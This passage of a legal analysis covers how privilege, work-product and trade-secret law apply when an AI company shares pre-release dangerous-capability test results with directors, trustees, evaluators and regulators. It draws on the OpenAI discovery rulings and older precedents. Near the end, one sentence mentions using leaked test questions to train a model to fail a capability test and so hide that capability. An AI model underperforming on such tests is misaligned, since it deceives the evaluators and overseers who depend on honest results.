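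The appeals court blocked that order in October 2025. It held that privilege depends on whether a company sought legal advice, and that the company does not lose privilege by using that advice to make business decisions. It also found that work-product protection applied, because FirstEnergy was already facing a criminal investigation and several lawsuits.

If a company really did ask its lawyers whether releasing a model would break the law, it does not lose privilege by acting on the answer. But the courts in the breach cases treated what companies did with a report as evidence of why they had commissioned it. A company that sends an assessment to its product managers before any lawyer has analysed it will struggle to persuade a judge that it wanted legal advice.

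FirstEnergy's lawyers were also investigating past conduct that might have been criminal, whereas a pre-release assessment tests a new product, much like a crash test on a new car. FirstEnergy would be a closer comparison if a company learned that customers had got past a released model's filters and asked a law firm whether the company had broken any reporting duty. A federal court in New York followed Kavanaugh's test in a similar case in 2015, after General Motors had sold cars with ignition switches that could fail while the car was being driven. The court protected notes of the interviews that outside lawyers had conducted while investigating the defect.

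Companies have reason to worry about a bad privilege ruling from a trial judge. As Kavanaugh explained, they have no automatic right to appeal it before trial, and by the time they can appeal, the other side has usually read the documents. KBR and FirstEnergy both needed mandamus, an exceptional order that appeals courts grant only for clear errors. The Supreme Court said in *Upjohn* that an uncertain privilege is "little better than no privilege at all".

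### The OpenAI order of October 2025

The nearest ruling on AI comes from the copyright litigation that authors and news publishers brought against OpenAI. On October 1, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected most of OpenAI's claims that it could withhold a range of internal documents, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025). The documents included messages about training models and plans for expanding the company's collection of books.

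The legal commentator Phil Favro, in *Lessons from the OpenAI Litigation on Safeguarding Privileged Information*, describes the rulings on technical material:

| Material | OpenAI's argument | What Wang decided |
|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet of prompts and the model's outputs | Staff and lawyers had written the prompts after in-house lawyers told them to work together on copyright compliance | OpenAI had to produce it as a business document |
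| Emails about training ChatGPT models | They contained requests for legal advice | OpenAI had to produce a general question between employees but could withhold a passage containing earlier legal advice |
| Slack messages about technical problems and related risks | They contained advice from in-house lawyers | OpenAI had to produce most of the employees' discussion but could withhold legal advice |
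| Slack messages about model safety and training | They contained earlier legal advice | OpenAI had to produce most of them but could withhold its lawyers' legal concerns |
| Slack channel created at the general counsel's direction | Its purpose was to seek and give legal advice | OpenAI could withhold some messages but had to produce several that neither asked for nor gave advice |

The spreadsheet matters most for dangerous-capability assessments, because the raw records of those tests are also prompts and outputs. It had no comments from in-house lawyers and was not labelled privileged or confidential. Two entries suggested contacting the lawyers, but Wang did not think that was enough. OpenAI at least had a clear legal question, whether its model's outputs infringed copyright. A spreadsheet from tests of whether a model can help make a pathogen would have a weaker claim to privilege,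 because those tests don't address a legal question.

Some of the unprivileged safety messages were also awkward. Employees discussed not following legal advice, without saying what the advice was, and asked whether the lawyers had answered a pending question. These messages were not privileged because they did not reveal what a lawyer or client had said in confidence. In a dispute over an AI company's release, a plaintiff might be able to obtain a message like "legal wants us to wait, but let's go ahead" for the same reason, and a jury would probably remember it.

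Another part of the order dealt with Slack messages about deleting books that OpenAI had taken from Library Genesis, a library of pirated works. *OpenAI loses yet another discovery motion* (2025), by the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, reproduces the passage. OpenAI had withheld the whole conversation among ten people, including Jason Kwon, one of its lawyers, who had only renamed the channel from "excise-libgen" to "project-clear". Wang found that most of the messages plainly contained no request for legal advice, and that renaming the channel did not make them privileged.

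Favro advises labeling privileged documents and adding a sentence on their purpose when creating them, because a judge may distrust an explanation that first appears in court. This advice is compatible with Kavanaugh's remark about magic words, despite a slight tension, because a label is evidence of an existing legal purpose but cannot supply one. Favro also stresses that Wang never excluded technical subjects from privilege. OpenAI could keep its lawyers' legal advice about model safety confidential.

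The order is one magistrate judge's ruling in a copyright case, and OpenAI might have had more success with better records. No court appears to have ruled yet on whether a dangerous-capability assessment is privileged.

Courts have been more protective when lawyers test a model for a lawsuit. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, authors' lawyers tested prompts on ChatGPT while preparing their case. According to Akin's *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit*, they had to disclose all the prompts and outputs behind the results cited in their complaint, but not their other tests, because OpenAI had not shown a compelling need for those. An AI company facing a lawsuit over a biological attack could make the same argument about tests its lawyers designed for the defence. If it relied on favourable results in court, it should expect to disclose how it got them.

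Employees can also lose protection by discussing a legal problem with a chatbot instead of a lawyer. In February 2026 a New York federal judge, Jed Rakoff, ruled that neither privilege nor work-product protection covered a criminal defendant's exchanges with the consumer version of Claude. According to the law firm O'Melveny (2026), he ruled this way because the exchanges were not confidential and the defendant had not held them at his lawyer's direction. A manager who used a consumer chatbot to think through the liability from a bad test result could have the same problem.

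### Applying the tests to the uplift trial

The testers' report in the running example is very unlikely to be privileged under either federal test, because they wrote it for management, not to get legal advice. Sending it to the general counsel afterwards does not change why they wrote it. The general counsel's memo on liability is privileged, and the company could withhold it and hand over the rest.

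Suppose instead that the general counsel orders the trial, saying the legal department needs the results to advise whether a release would be negligent. Under Kavanaugh's test, the company has a plausible argument because it had a real legal question. Under the Ninth Circuit's test, it probably loses if management mainly wanted to know whether the model was ready. Even in Washington, D.C., where judges have to follow Kavanaugh, Clark Hill could not protect a report full of practical recommendations, and advice to delay a release until a filter works looks very much like one of those recommendations.

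Work-product protection is unlikely to apply in either version. Nobody outside the company has used the model, so nobody has been harmed or threatened to sue. Courts generally require something more definite than the possibility of a lawsuit, which a company that builds powerful AI can always imagine. Protection becomes more plausible once there has been an attack, or even a letter from a victim's lawyer, but later litigation would not retroactively protect the original report.

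A company policy that requires the test affects attorney-client privilege and work-product protection differently. Kavanaugh held that an investigation can be privileged even if company policy requires it, so a published promise to test every model would not rule out privilege. The same promise would nearly rule out work-product protection, because it shows that the company would have run the test and written the report with or without a lawsuit. Capital One had much the same problem with its earlier contract. Anthropic publishes test results with each release, so it would find it hard to describe the underlying tests as preparation for litigation.

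The same split applies when a statute requires the test. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large AI developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to summarise the results when they release a new frontier model. On Kavanaugh's reasoning, a company can still have privileged discussions about how to comply. It could ask a lawyer whether a particular finding triggers a duty to report, and the answer would be privileged. But the committee that drafted the federal work-product rule in 1970 said that the rule does not cover documents prepared under public requirements unrelated to litigation. And a company can't claim confidentiality for anything the law requires it to publish.

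So in most cases a company could give the testers' report to the trustee or the contracted evaluator, without the general counsel's memo, and waive no privilege, because the report isn't privileged. Privilege is harder to determine for tests that lawyers commission to answer a specific legal question, and for documents that mix legal advice with technical findings.

### In-house lawyers in Europe

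The general counsel's memo has less protection in Europe. In *Akzo Nobel Chemicals v Commission* (2010), the EU's highest court held that EU privilege did not cover emails between a manager and an in-house lawyer, which European Commission officials had copied during a competition inquiry. The lawyer belonged to the Dutch bar, but this did not change the result. EU privilege protects communications with independent lawyers for the client's defence, and the court reasoned that an employed lawyer depends too much on the employer to be independent, even when bound by professional rules.

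An earlier case limits the protection to lawyers entitled to practise in an EU country or, since its extension, the wider European Economic Area, so American outside counsel may not qualify either. A company worried about the Commission would need a European law firm to write the memo.

*Akzo Nobel* is about the Commission's competition inquiries, and EU countries can apply different rules in their own proceedings. The Commission also enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which let it demand documents from developers and fine them. No EU court appears to have decided whether *Akzo Nobel* applies to that enforcement. The argument about employed lawyers' independence would be easy to extend to it, so a cautious company would assume that the Commission could ask to see its general counsel's memo on the uplift trial.

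## Whether sharing with outside advisors waives privilege

Suppose a company's general counsel ordered the uplift trial to get advice on negligence, and a judge accepted that explanation, so the testers' report is privileged. The company can still waive that privilege by showing the report to an outsider, usually even one who has promised secrecy, because disclosure is inconsistent with a confidential relationship between lawyer and client. To avoid waiver, the company needs a legal reason to treat the outsider as part of that relationship, and courts recognise only a few.

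### Experts who help the lawyer

Lawyers sometimes need an expert's help to understand their own client. Kovel, a former tax agent with accounting skills, worked for a tax law firm. When a grand jury asked what one of the firm's clients had told him, he refused to answer. The trial judge thought privilege never extended beyond lawyers and sentenced him to a year in prison for contempt. In *United States v. Kovel* (Friendly, 1961), the federal appeals court in New York set the sentence aside and sent the case back for more evidence.

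Friendly compared the accountant to an interpreter. A client who speaks only a foreign language does not lose privilege by bringing a translator, and accounting is a foreign language to many lawyers. On this reasoning, privilege covers what a client tells an expert if:

- the client speaks in confidence;
- the purpose is to get legal advice from the lawyer;
- the expert's help is necessary, or at least highly useful, for the client and lawyer to consult effectively.

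If the client wants the expert's own advice rather than the lawyer's, there is no privilege. Friendly also warned that lawyers could not create privilege by putting "accountants, scientists or investigators on their payrolls" when those people work independently. A client who talks to an accountant first and consults a lawyer later has no privilege for the first conversation. Friendly admitted that this distinction might look rather arbitrary.

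A biologist fits the rule well when she explains a virology score to the general counsel so that the general counsel can decide whether the company has a duty to report it. If the company asks an evaluator whether the model is safe enough to release, the evaluator does not fit the rule, because the company would want that judgement even if it had no lawyers.

The same appeals court later took a narrower view of the privilege in *United States v. Ackert*. An investment banker, Ackert, had discussed a proposed investment with Paramount, and the company's tax lawyer then asked him for details. According to Lexplug's *United States v. Ackert*, the court refused to protect his conversations with the lawyer because he was supplying new information, not translating what the client had said. The lawyer's need for that information did not make it privileged. A contracted evaluator who runs new tests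 also supplies new information.

Courts still read the exception narrowly. Commenting on an August 2025 ruling by a Delaware bankruptcy court, McGuireWoods (2025) says the privilege covers only consultants a client needs in order to communicate with its lawyers, usually just translators or interpreters. An AI company that hires an evaluator through its law firm, as Eichen and colleagues advise, can therefore argue that sharing information with the evaluator doesn't waive privilege, but a court might disagree.

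### Outsiders who work like employees

A different rule covers outsiders who do an employee's job. Bieter was a Minnesota partnership formed to develop farmland. It hired Dennis Klohs as a consultant under a contract stating that he was not its agent, employee or partner. But he worked from its office every day, looked for tenants, appeared for it at public hearings and often met its lawyers alone. When Bieter sued rival developers, the defendants asked for its lawyers' letters to Klohs, and a magistrate judge ruled that disclosure to him had destroyed any privilege.

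The federal appeals court for Minnesota and neighbouring states overturned that ruling. Heaney (1994), in *In Re Bieter Company*, reasoned that a lawyer may need to talk to such a person as frankly as to any employee, and called Klohs "the functional equivalent of an employee". A company relying on this rule must first show that the outsider has that kind of relationship with it. It must then satisfy the test that the court already used for real employees:

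1. The purpose of the communication was to get legal advice.
2. The person made it at a superior's direction.
3. The superior asked for it so that the company could get legal advice.
4. Its subject was within the person's duties.
5. The company did not spread it beyond people who needed to know its contents.

The Ninth Circuit adopted *Bieter* in a criminal case, *United States v. Graf* (Tallman, 2010). James Graf helped found a fraudulent health insurance business that sold coverage to more than 20,000 people. He held no official title, probably because California had barred him from insurance work, but he managed employees and was the main contact for the company's lawyers. After the government intervened, a court appointed an independent manager to run the company, and the manager waived its privilege. The lawyers then testified against Graf.

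Graf argued that he was only a consultant and that some of the privilege belonged to him. The court held that he was a functional employee and that the privilege belonged to the company alone. To claim a personal privilege, he would have had to make clear to the lawyers that he wanted advice for himself on matters outside the company's affairs. The same rule applies to an outside advisor who writes a frank warning to an AI company's general counsel. Even if the letter is privileged, new management or a receiver can later release it, and the advisor can't object.

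Lower courts have reached mixed results on whether to treat outside advisers as the equivalent of employees. A California federal court did so for Campbell, an adviser to Google, according to Presnell on Privileges (2013). He had no formal agreement with Google before 2007. Microsoft failed with a similar claim about a consultant in 2009. The Ninth Circuit gave lower courts no list of factors to apply, and some courts don't accept the doctrine at all, according to Presnell on Privileges (2020).

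An unpaid council member who attends a few meetings a year would probably not qualify under the doctrine, because the member does not speak for the company, manage anyone or work on its projects day to day. The company could strengthen its claim by giving the member an office, regular duties and a manager to report to, but each of those would make the member less independent. This is a problem for outside oversight, because the ties that support a privilege claim also give people less reason to trust the advisor.

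### Directors and trustees

Sharing legal advice with directors is less likely to waive privilege than sharing it with any of the other four outsiders. A corporation can talk to its lawyers only through people with authority to act for it, and the directors are among them. When the general counsel sends the board a memo on liability, the client is receiving its own legal advice, even if an independent director has a job elsewhere.

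The director still has to treat the memo as belonging to the company. For example, forwarding it to colleagues at an investment fund could waive the privilege if the director had authority to disclose it. If the director did not, forwarding it would lead to a dispute about authority. A document also does not become privileged because someone reads it as a director, as Target found with its chief executive's emails to the board.

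No court appears to have decided whether showing privileged material to a trustee of a body like Anthropic's Trust waives privilege, and a cautious general counsel would assume that it does. Trustees do not sit on the board, and nobody at the company directs their work, so neither the rule for directors nor the test for functional employees fits them well. A right to request information may oblige the company to hand over a document, but it does not make the trustee part of the client.

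### A shared legal interest

Two parties with separate lawyers can sometimes exchange privileged material without waiving privilege because they face a legal problem together. A proposed federal rule covers what a client or its lawyer tells "a lawyer representing another in a matter of common interest". Congress never enacted the rule, but courts often treat it as a fair statement of the law. The document must already be privileged, and the parties must exchange it in confidence to pursue a shared legal interest in it, rather than a merely commercial one.

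New York adds a condition that would exclude most safety work. In *Ambac Assur. Corp. v. Countrywide Home Loans, Inc* (2016), an insurer of mortgage-backed securities sued the lender Countrywide and its buyer, Bank of America. The insurer wanted messages the two companies had exchanged while preparing their merger, and the bank argued that both had needed legal advice to complete it. The New York Court of Appeals ruled, by four votes to two, that sharing privileged messages waives the privilege unless they relate to pending or reasonably anticipated litigation.

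The majority thought that people facing a lawsuit together might not coordinate at all if a court could force them to disclose what they said to each other. It saw no such danger for people working on a business deal or some other common problem. Preventing a biological attack falls into this second category until someone threatens to sue.

Minkoff, Hyland and Gong note in *N.Y. Court of Appeals Narrowly Interprets Common Interest Exception to Attorney-Client Privilege* that the ruling conflicts with the approach of many federal courts, including the federal appeals court in New York. The federal approach would not help an AI company facing an injury claim under New York law, because the state's privilege rules apply to that claim even in federal court.

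California has a different rule on sharing. Under section 912 of its Evidence Code, the holder of the privilege waives it by disclosing a significant part of the communication without coercion. But a confidential disclosure is not a waiver if it is reasonably necessary to accomplish the purpose for which the client consulted the lawyer, even if there is no lawsuit. If the general counsel can't advise on negligence without a council member's view of the biology, the company could argue that it had to show the member part of the report. Its argument would be much weaker if it sent the report so that the council could oversee management, since it did not consult the lawyer for that purpose.

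To use a common-interest agreement, the Trust would hire its own lawyer, and the company's lawyer would send the memo to that lawyer under a written agreement identifying the legal problem the Trust and the company share. If an attack has already happened and both expect lawsuits, this might preserve privilege even in New York. But before a release, the trustee mainly wants to know whether the company is behaving safely, and a judge may not regard that as a shared legal interest.

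### Why work product survives more sharing

Work-product protection, by contrast, is meant to stop an opponent from taking a lawyer's preparation for a case, so showing the material to someone who is not an opponent may not waive the protection. *USA v. Deloitte LLP* (Sentelle, 2010) applied this reasoning to material shared with an outside auditor.

Dow Chemical was fighting the US government over the tax treatment of two partnerships. Its auditor, Deloitte, wanted to check whether Dow had set aside enough money in case it lost. Deloitte would not give Dow's accounts a clean audit opinion without seeing two documents, a tax opinion from outside lawyers and a memo by an accountant and an in-house lawyer. The government accepted that both documents were work product but argued that Dow had waived the protection by giving them to Deloitte.

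The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. disagreed. A company waives work-product protection by disclosing material to an adversary, or to someone likely to pass it to one. The court asked only whether Deloitte could be Dow's adversary in the kind of lawsuit that the documents addressed. Deloitte might have had a dispute with Dow over something else, but it was not going to sue Dow over the partnerships' taxes.

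The court also asked whether Dow could reasonably expect secrecy. It found that Dow could, because auditors have a professional duty to keep clients' information confidential. Where there is no such duty, a contract can make the expectation reasonable if it is "relatively strong and sufficiently unqualified". In earlier cases the same court had found two government promises insufficient: one to keep information confidential "to the extent possible", and one only to give notice before releasing documents.

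Like Deloitte, a contracted evaluator judges the company independently and needs sensitive material to do so. It is also unlikely to be the plaintiff if the company is sued after a biological attack. Sentelle saw that auditors can more or less compel disclosure by refusing to give a clean opinion, and he worried that treating such disclosure as waiver would make companies less candid with them. His argument would apply to AI auditors too if they had similar leverage, as Brundage and colleagues want.

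Unlike accountants, AI evaluators have no established professional code, so the contract has to create the duty of secrecy. Many evaluators also publish their findings, and a contract that lets them publish whatever they think important would not give the company a reasonable expectation of secrecy. The contract would need to separate the test results the evaluator may publish from the lawyers' material it may not.

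*Deloitte* does not protect an evaluator's own conclusions about the uplift trial either, because they do not record any lawyer's thinking. The auditor in that case had also written a memo about a meeting with Dow's lawyers, and the court held that the memo might contain Dow's work product because it recorded the lawyers' thinking. The court sent the question back so that the trial judge could read the memo.

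Pre-release tests rarely count as work product, so *Deloitte* matters more after an incident, when the evaluator asks to see an analysis that the company's lawyers wrote for an expected lawsuit.

### Regulators and selective waiver

Under the doctrine of selective waiver, a company can show a privileged report to the government without having to give it to private plaintiffs. One federal appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, accepts this doctrine. In *Diversified Industries Inc v. H Meredith*, Diversified had hired a law firm to investigate suspected bribery and later gave the firm's report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which had subpoenaed it. A plaintiff then asked for the same report. In 1978 the full court held that the company had waived privilege only with respect to the Commission. It feared that a stricter rule would discourage companies from hiring independent lawyers to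 investigate them.

Nearly every other federal appeals court to consider selective waiver has rejected it, although that concern is sensible and resembles the case for sharing safety findings. The Ninth Circuit did so in *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012). A lawyer for the heirs of Superman's creators had asked federal prosecutors to investigate the theft of his files. He gave the prosecutors privileged documents after they promised not to show the documents to private parties except as the law required. The court held that he had waived the privilege as to everyone. It reasoned that privilege exists so that clients will speak openly to their lawyers, and that a rule encouraging people to cooperate with the government serves a different purpose. Congress could create such a rule, as it has for banks that share material with their supervisors, but it had declined to adopt a general one.

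For an AI company in California, then, a confidentiality agreement with a government institute would probably not preserve privilege in a federal-law case. It is less clear whether work-product protection would survive. In *Deloitte*, the court distinguished an earlier case in which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had given expense documents to a Defense Department audit agency. The university lost its protection because the department was the most likely opponent in any dispute over expenses. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation does not prosecute companies, but it belongs to the federal government, so a judge might ask which part of the government the company expected to face in court.

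When a company deliberately shares a privileged report, Rule 502 can limit the scope of the waiver but doesn't prevent it. If the report goes to a federal agency, the rule's limit on subject-matter waiver helps to protect the company's other documents, but the report itself gets no new protection. The rule also excuses inadvertent disclosures to a federal agency or in a federal proceeding if the holder took reasonable steps to prevent and correct the mistake, but a planned briefing isn't inadvertent. The UK AI Security Institute isn't a US federal agency, so even the limit on subject-matter waiver would not apply to a report sent there.

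The rule's strongest protection is a federal court order that disclosure connected with the litigation before that court does not waive privilege. The order binds other courts too. A company that wants to brief a trustee before a release has no lawsuit, so it cannot get such an order. It can sign a contract with the trustee agreeing that privilege is not waived, but that contract does not bind a future plaintiff who has not signed it.

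Whether a private disclosure outside court waives privilege depends on older case law, which partly favors companies. In *In re von Bulow* (1987), a lawyer had published a book describing conversations with his client, Claus von Bülow. The federal appeals court in New York held that von Bülow had waived privilege only for what the book disclosed, because he was not using the disclosures against his opponent in court. If other courts followed this, a company that showed one privileged memo to a council member would lose privilege for that memo but probably keep it for its other legal files.

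### The OpenAI waiver dispute

The copyright litigation against OpenAI shows how uncertain these rules can be. In 2018 an employee downloaded pirated books from Library Genesis. OpenAI used them to build two datasets, Books1 and Books2, which it used to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and deleted in mid-2022. In March 2024 its lawyers told the authors suing it that it had deleted the datasets "due to their non-use".

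The authors wanted to know more. At a deposition in January 2025, one of OpenAI's in-house lawyers testified that company lawyers had been involved in the decision, and OpenAI's counsel then stopped him from saying more about it. In June OpenAI tried to withdraw its statement about non-use. By July it was telling the authors that all its reasons for the deletion were privileged.

On November 24, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ruled that OpenAI had waived privilege over its 2022 communications about the reasons for the deletion, and over those that mentioned Library Genesis. She ordered OpenAI to produce them and to let the authors question its in-house lawyers. Wang thought the messages would probably help show wilful infringement, which can raise damages to $150,000 per work, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025).

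Wang gave three grounds. Stein, the district judge in charge of the litigation, rejected each of them on February 6, 2026.

**Partial disclosure.** OpenAI had insisted that all its reasons were privileged. Wang relied on that claim to conclude that OpenAI had disclosed a privileged reason by mentioning non-use. Stein replied that the statement was never privileged, and quoted the appeals court's holding in *FirstEnergy* that disclosing unprivileged material "never waives" the privilege.

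**A "moving target".** Wang also thought waiver was a fitting response to OpenAI's changes of position. OpenAI had given a reason, claimed that all its reasons were privileged, conceded that some aspects were not, and then withdrawn the original statement. Stein thought OpenAI had been clumsy, and wrong to stop its witness from answering questions about unprivileged facts. But it had consistently claimed privilege for communications with its lawyers, and he did not think its missteps justified taking that privilege away.

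**State of mind.** Wang held that a company that denies wilful infringement is claiming to have acted in good faith, so its opponents may see what its lawyers told it. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang rules v OpenAI again holding waived attorney client privilege* (2025) quotes her offer to let OpenAI keep its privilege if it gave up both its good-faith defence and any factual arguments against wilfulness. Stein held that this went too far, because the authors had to prove wilfulness and OpenAI could deny it without relying on legal advice. OpenAI would waive privilege only if it offered evidence that it believed its conduct was lawful, which it had promised not to do.

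OpenAI (2025) also argued that even if the letters did reveal a privileged reason, Rule 502 prevented a wider waiver because the disclosure was inadvertent and had not put the authors at a disadvantage. Stein did not need to decide that argument. Both judges agreed that the authors had not shown enough for the crime-fraud exception to apply.

Stein's first answer, the most useful one for outside advisors, is that disclosing an unprivileged fact does not waive privilege, even if lawyers discussed it at length. A company can tell a trustee that its model helped novices with one step in making a weapon, and that it delayed the release to build a better filter. It would risk waiving privilege if it added that its lawyers had warned of liability, because that would reveal legal advice.

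His third answer implies a risk in later litigation. Suppose the company releases the model, someone uses it in an attack, and the victims sue. The company can argue that its safeguards were adequate. But if its managers testify that they believed the release was lawful, the victims could ask to see the advice behind that belief, including a memo the company never showed to outsiders.

The dispute also gives lawyers a good reason to be cautious. OpenAI spent more than ten weeks under an order to disclose its lawyers' messages, and might have lost the dispute. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026) reports that Stein told the company at a January hearing that its waffling was "not a good look". OpenAI might have avoided much of this by deciding at the start which facts it regarded as unprivileged and not changing its position.

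### The five outsiders

The table uses the version of the running example that most favours secrecy. It assumes that the testers' report and the general counsel's memo are both privileged, that both also count as work product because the company expects a particular lawsuit, and that each outsider has signed a confidentiality agreement.

| Outsider | Attorney-client privilege | Work product | Likely result | What would change it |
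|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent director | Survives, because the board acts for the client | Survives | Can read both documents | Forwarding them to people outside the company |
| Trustee | Probably lost, though no court has decided | Probably survives | Gets the facts and results, without the memo | A separate lawyer for the trust and a shared legal interest; in New York, also pending or expected litigation |
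| Unpaid council member | Lost in most courts | Probably survives if the agreement is strict | Gets the facts and results, without the memo | Daily work on the company's behalf, or a California court finding that the lawyer needed the member's help |
| Contracted evaluator | Lost if the company wants the evaluator's own verdict | Probably survives, unless the evaluator may publish it | Gets the full test record, without the memo | Hiring the evaluator only to help the lawyer understand the results |
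| Government official | Lost in nearly all federal courts | Uncertain, since the government may be an opponent | Gets a factual report written for the purpose | A statute that preserves privilege, or a court that follows *Diversified* |

If the company expects no lawsuit, the work-product column no longer applies, and only the director can safely read the memo. In the original example, the testers' report isn't privileged, so all five can read it.

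### Giving advisors the facts without the advice

Companies can avoid most of these problems by writing two documents. In the first, the testers report what they did, how the groups scored, which safeguards failed and what they would fix. They address it to the people who decide on the release, and the company does not claim privilege for it. The general counsel then writes a memo that applies the law to those facts, and sends it only to managers and directors who need the advice.

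The outside advisors get the first document under confidentiality agreements, along with the transcripts and graders' marks if they need them. To judge whether a model is too dangerous to release, a biologist on the advisory council needs to know how the novices performed, but has little need for a lawyer's estimate of damages.

Sharing the facts without the legal analysis works best when the company separates them from the start. If the only written account of the test is a lawyer's report, someone must later redact everything but the facts, and may remove too much. The company can instead write a new factual summary from the test records. The summary should leave out the lawyers' views of those records, or a plaintiff will argue that the company disclosed part of the privileged report.

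Staff can also undo the separation by pasting the lawyer's memo into a consumer chatbot, as Judge Rakoff's ruling in *United States v. Heppner* (2026) suggests. Other courts have been more willing to protect work product. Weinstein, Richter and Epstein, in *Are AI Legal Chats by Non-Lawyer Officers and Directors Discoverable?*, describe three 2026 rulings, in Michigan, Colorado and Texas, that protected litigants' own use of AI tools because that use was unlikely to give an opponent access to the material.

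The company gives up any claim of privilege over the factual report by splitting the documents, though that claim was weak if management needed the report to decide on the release.

The advisors also lose information if they can't see the memo. A trustee won't learn that the general counsel called the release reckless, which might be the most important sentence in the file. The independent directors can read the memo and act on it. A trustee with the full test results can also hire a separate lawyer to assess them, and that lawyer's advice would belong to the trust.

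## Whether sharing endangers trade-secret protection

In most cases a company can show the testers' report to an outside advisor without waiving privilege. But the report may contain prompts, grading rubrics and notes on how engineers trained the model, all of which a rival could use. A general counsel might therefore object that the company will lose its trade secrets if it shows the report to outsiders.

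### Sharing under a duty of confidence

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets companies sue in federal court when someone takes or leaks their trade secrets. It also changed the economic-value requirement in the definition of a trade secret in Title 18 of the U.S. Code. The information must now be valuable because people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. The earlier definition referred to "the public" instead of people who could profit. An AI company therefore mainly has to consider what other developers know.

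In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court wrote that if an owner reveals a trade secret to people with no obligation to protect it, "his property right is extinguished". Monsanto, which made pesticides, had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data on its products. It objected when Congress let the agency disclose such data and use them to assess rivals' applications. The law had promised confidentiality for trade secrets submitted between 1972 and 1978. The Court held that the data Monsanto submitted in that period remained its property, and that the government might owe compensation for disclosing them. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted after the law changed in 1978, because it knew then that the agency could disclose them.

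Private companies share secrets on the same basis. Rockwell, a maker of printing presses, gave its suppliers drawings of the parts they made for it. The suppliers signed confidentiality agreements that required them to return the drawings, but Rockwell did not enforce that term. When it sued a competitor that had obtained some of the drawings, the trial judge ruled that Rockwell had been too careless to have a trade secret. A federal appeals court reversed that ruling in *Rockwell Graphic Systems v. DEV Industries* (1991) and sent the case to trial. It reasoned that precautions cost money and get in the way of work, so courts can't require perfect security.

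In the running example, the independent director already owes the company a duty of confidence. The trustee, the council member and the evaluator should each sign a confidentiality agreement before they see anything. A US federal official who discloses a company's trade secrets without authorisation commits a crime, but that law would not bind an official in London, so the company would need separate terms with the UK AI Security Institute. If someone forgets to sign, the company can still argue that the circumstances implied a duty of confidence, which the statute recognises, but it would have to prove this in court, possibly years later.

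### Reasonable measures for an outside advisor

No statute lists the precautions that a company must take before it shows a safety report to an advisor. These are the usual ones:

- **A confidentiality agreement.** It should identify the material, limit its use to the safety review and name the people with whom the advisor may discuss it. It should last as long as the secret has value, because some courts have treated a secret as lost once a time-limited agreement expired.
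- **A reading room.** The advisor reads the most sensitive pages at the company's offices or on a device that the company controls.
- **Logging.** The company records who opened which file and when, which helps it trace a leak and prove to a judge that it took care.
- **Limits on copying.** The company marks each page as confidential, blocks downloads and collects the advisor's notes if they contain secrets.
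- **Conflict rules.** Advisors disclose their other clients and investments, and those who work for a rival do not see material that would help it.

The strictest version of each measure would make some reviews impossible. A trustee can read a twenty-page report on a company laptop, but an evaluator who wants to regrade 500 transcripts needs to run software on them. The company could let the evaluator run that software on company machines and take away only the results. For material too sensitive for that, Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI to summarise or analyse it for the auditor. The auditor would have to trust the summary, so this works better for a trade secret that is peripheral to the inquiry than for the test results themselves.

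Conflicts are hard to avoid because few groups can test for dangerous capabilities, and the good ones work for several developers. METR's pilot exercise alone involved four competing companies. An evaluator who has seen how one company gets the best performance from its model can hardly forget it when testing another's. Memorising the information is no defence, since the Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined* says that facts an employee carries away in memory can be trade secrets. It treats personal skills separately, but an evaluator's growing skill can be difficult to distinguish from a client's secret.

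Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods when people move between auditing and industry, but a company could have trouble enforcing one. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a judge cannot bar someone from taking a job, and can attach conditions to the job only on evidence that the person threatens to misuse a secret, not merely because they know it. California also voids most contracts that restrain people from practising a lawful profession. A company is therefore safer restricting which files an evaluator sees than relying on control over where the evaluator works next.

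If an advisor leaks a secret, the company can sue for its losses and the leaker's gains, and a court can add up to twice that amount if the leak was wilful and malicious. Recovering anything from the rival that benefited is harder. xAI, the developer of Grok, accused OpenAI of obtaining its secrets through former xAI employees. In June 2026 a federal judge dismissed the case for good because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. A company that fears leaks therefore has good reason to focus on the precautions, and some reason to keep its most valuable methods out of the file.

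### Which parts of an assessment qualify

Some parts of an assessment meet the statutory test for a trade secret better than others. Courts have not ruled on these parts for AI safety work, so the ratings below apply the general definition.

| Material | Claim to protection | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods and use of computing power | Strong | Rivals could copy the methods or use the figures to plan their own training |
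| Techniques for bringing out a model's full ability | Fairly strong | They save a rival months of trial and error |
| Test questions and grading rubrics | Moderate | They cost money to write, but many are public or belong to an outside evaluator |
| The bare fact that a model has a dangerous capability | Weak or contested | It doesn't tell a rival how to build anything |

Training details get into safety files because evaluators need them to interpret results. For example, a model trained on a large collection of virology papers may score well on questions taken from those papers without being much use in a laboratory. The evaluator may need to know what was in the collection but probably doesn't need the full training recipe, which the company can often remove without harming the review.

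Test questions lose much of their value if they leak, because a developer could train a model on the answers and make it look more capable than it is. A company that wants to hide a capability could use leaked questions to teach the model to fail the test. Both risks are good reasons to keep the questions secret, but the trade-secret statute protects economic value, and the value of test questions is partly scientific. An evaluator may also own the questions and have its own reasons to keep them from the developer.

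The finding itself has the weakest claim to trade-secret protection. A rival who learns that the unreleased model in the running example helped novices with one step in making a biological weapon does not learn which data or training produced that ability. After release, the rival may be able to test the model directly, and the statute expressly treats reverse engineering as a proper way to learn a secret. Such a test might not reveal the finding, because the public version's safeguards may refuse questions that an unguarded internal version would answer. But Anthropic publishes its judgements on whether its models cross its biological-risk thresholds, and a company can't keep a fact as a trade secret after publishing it.

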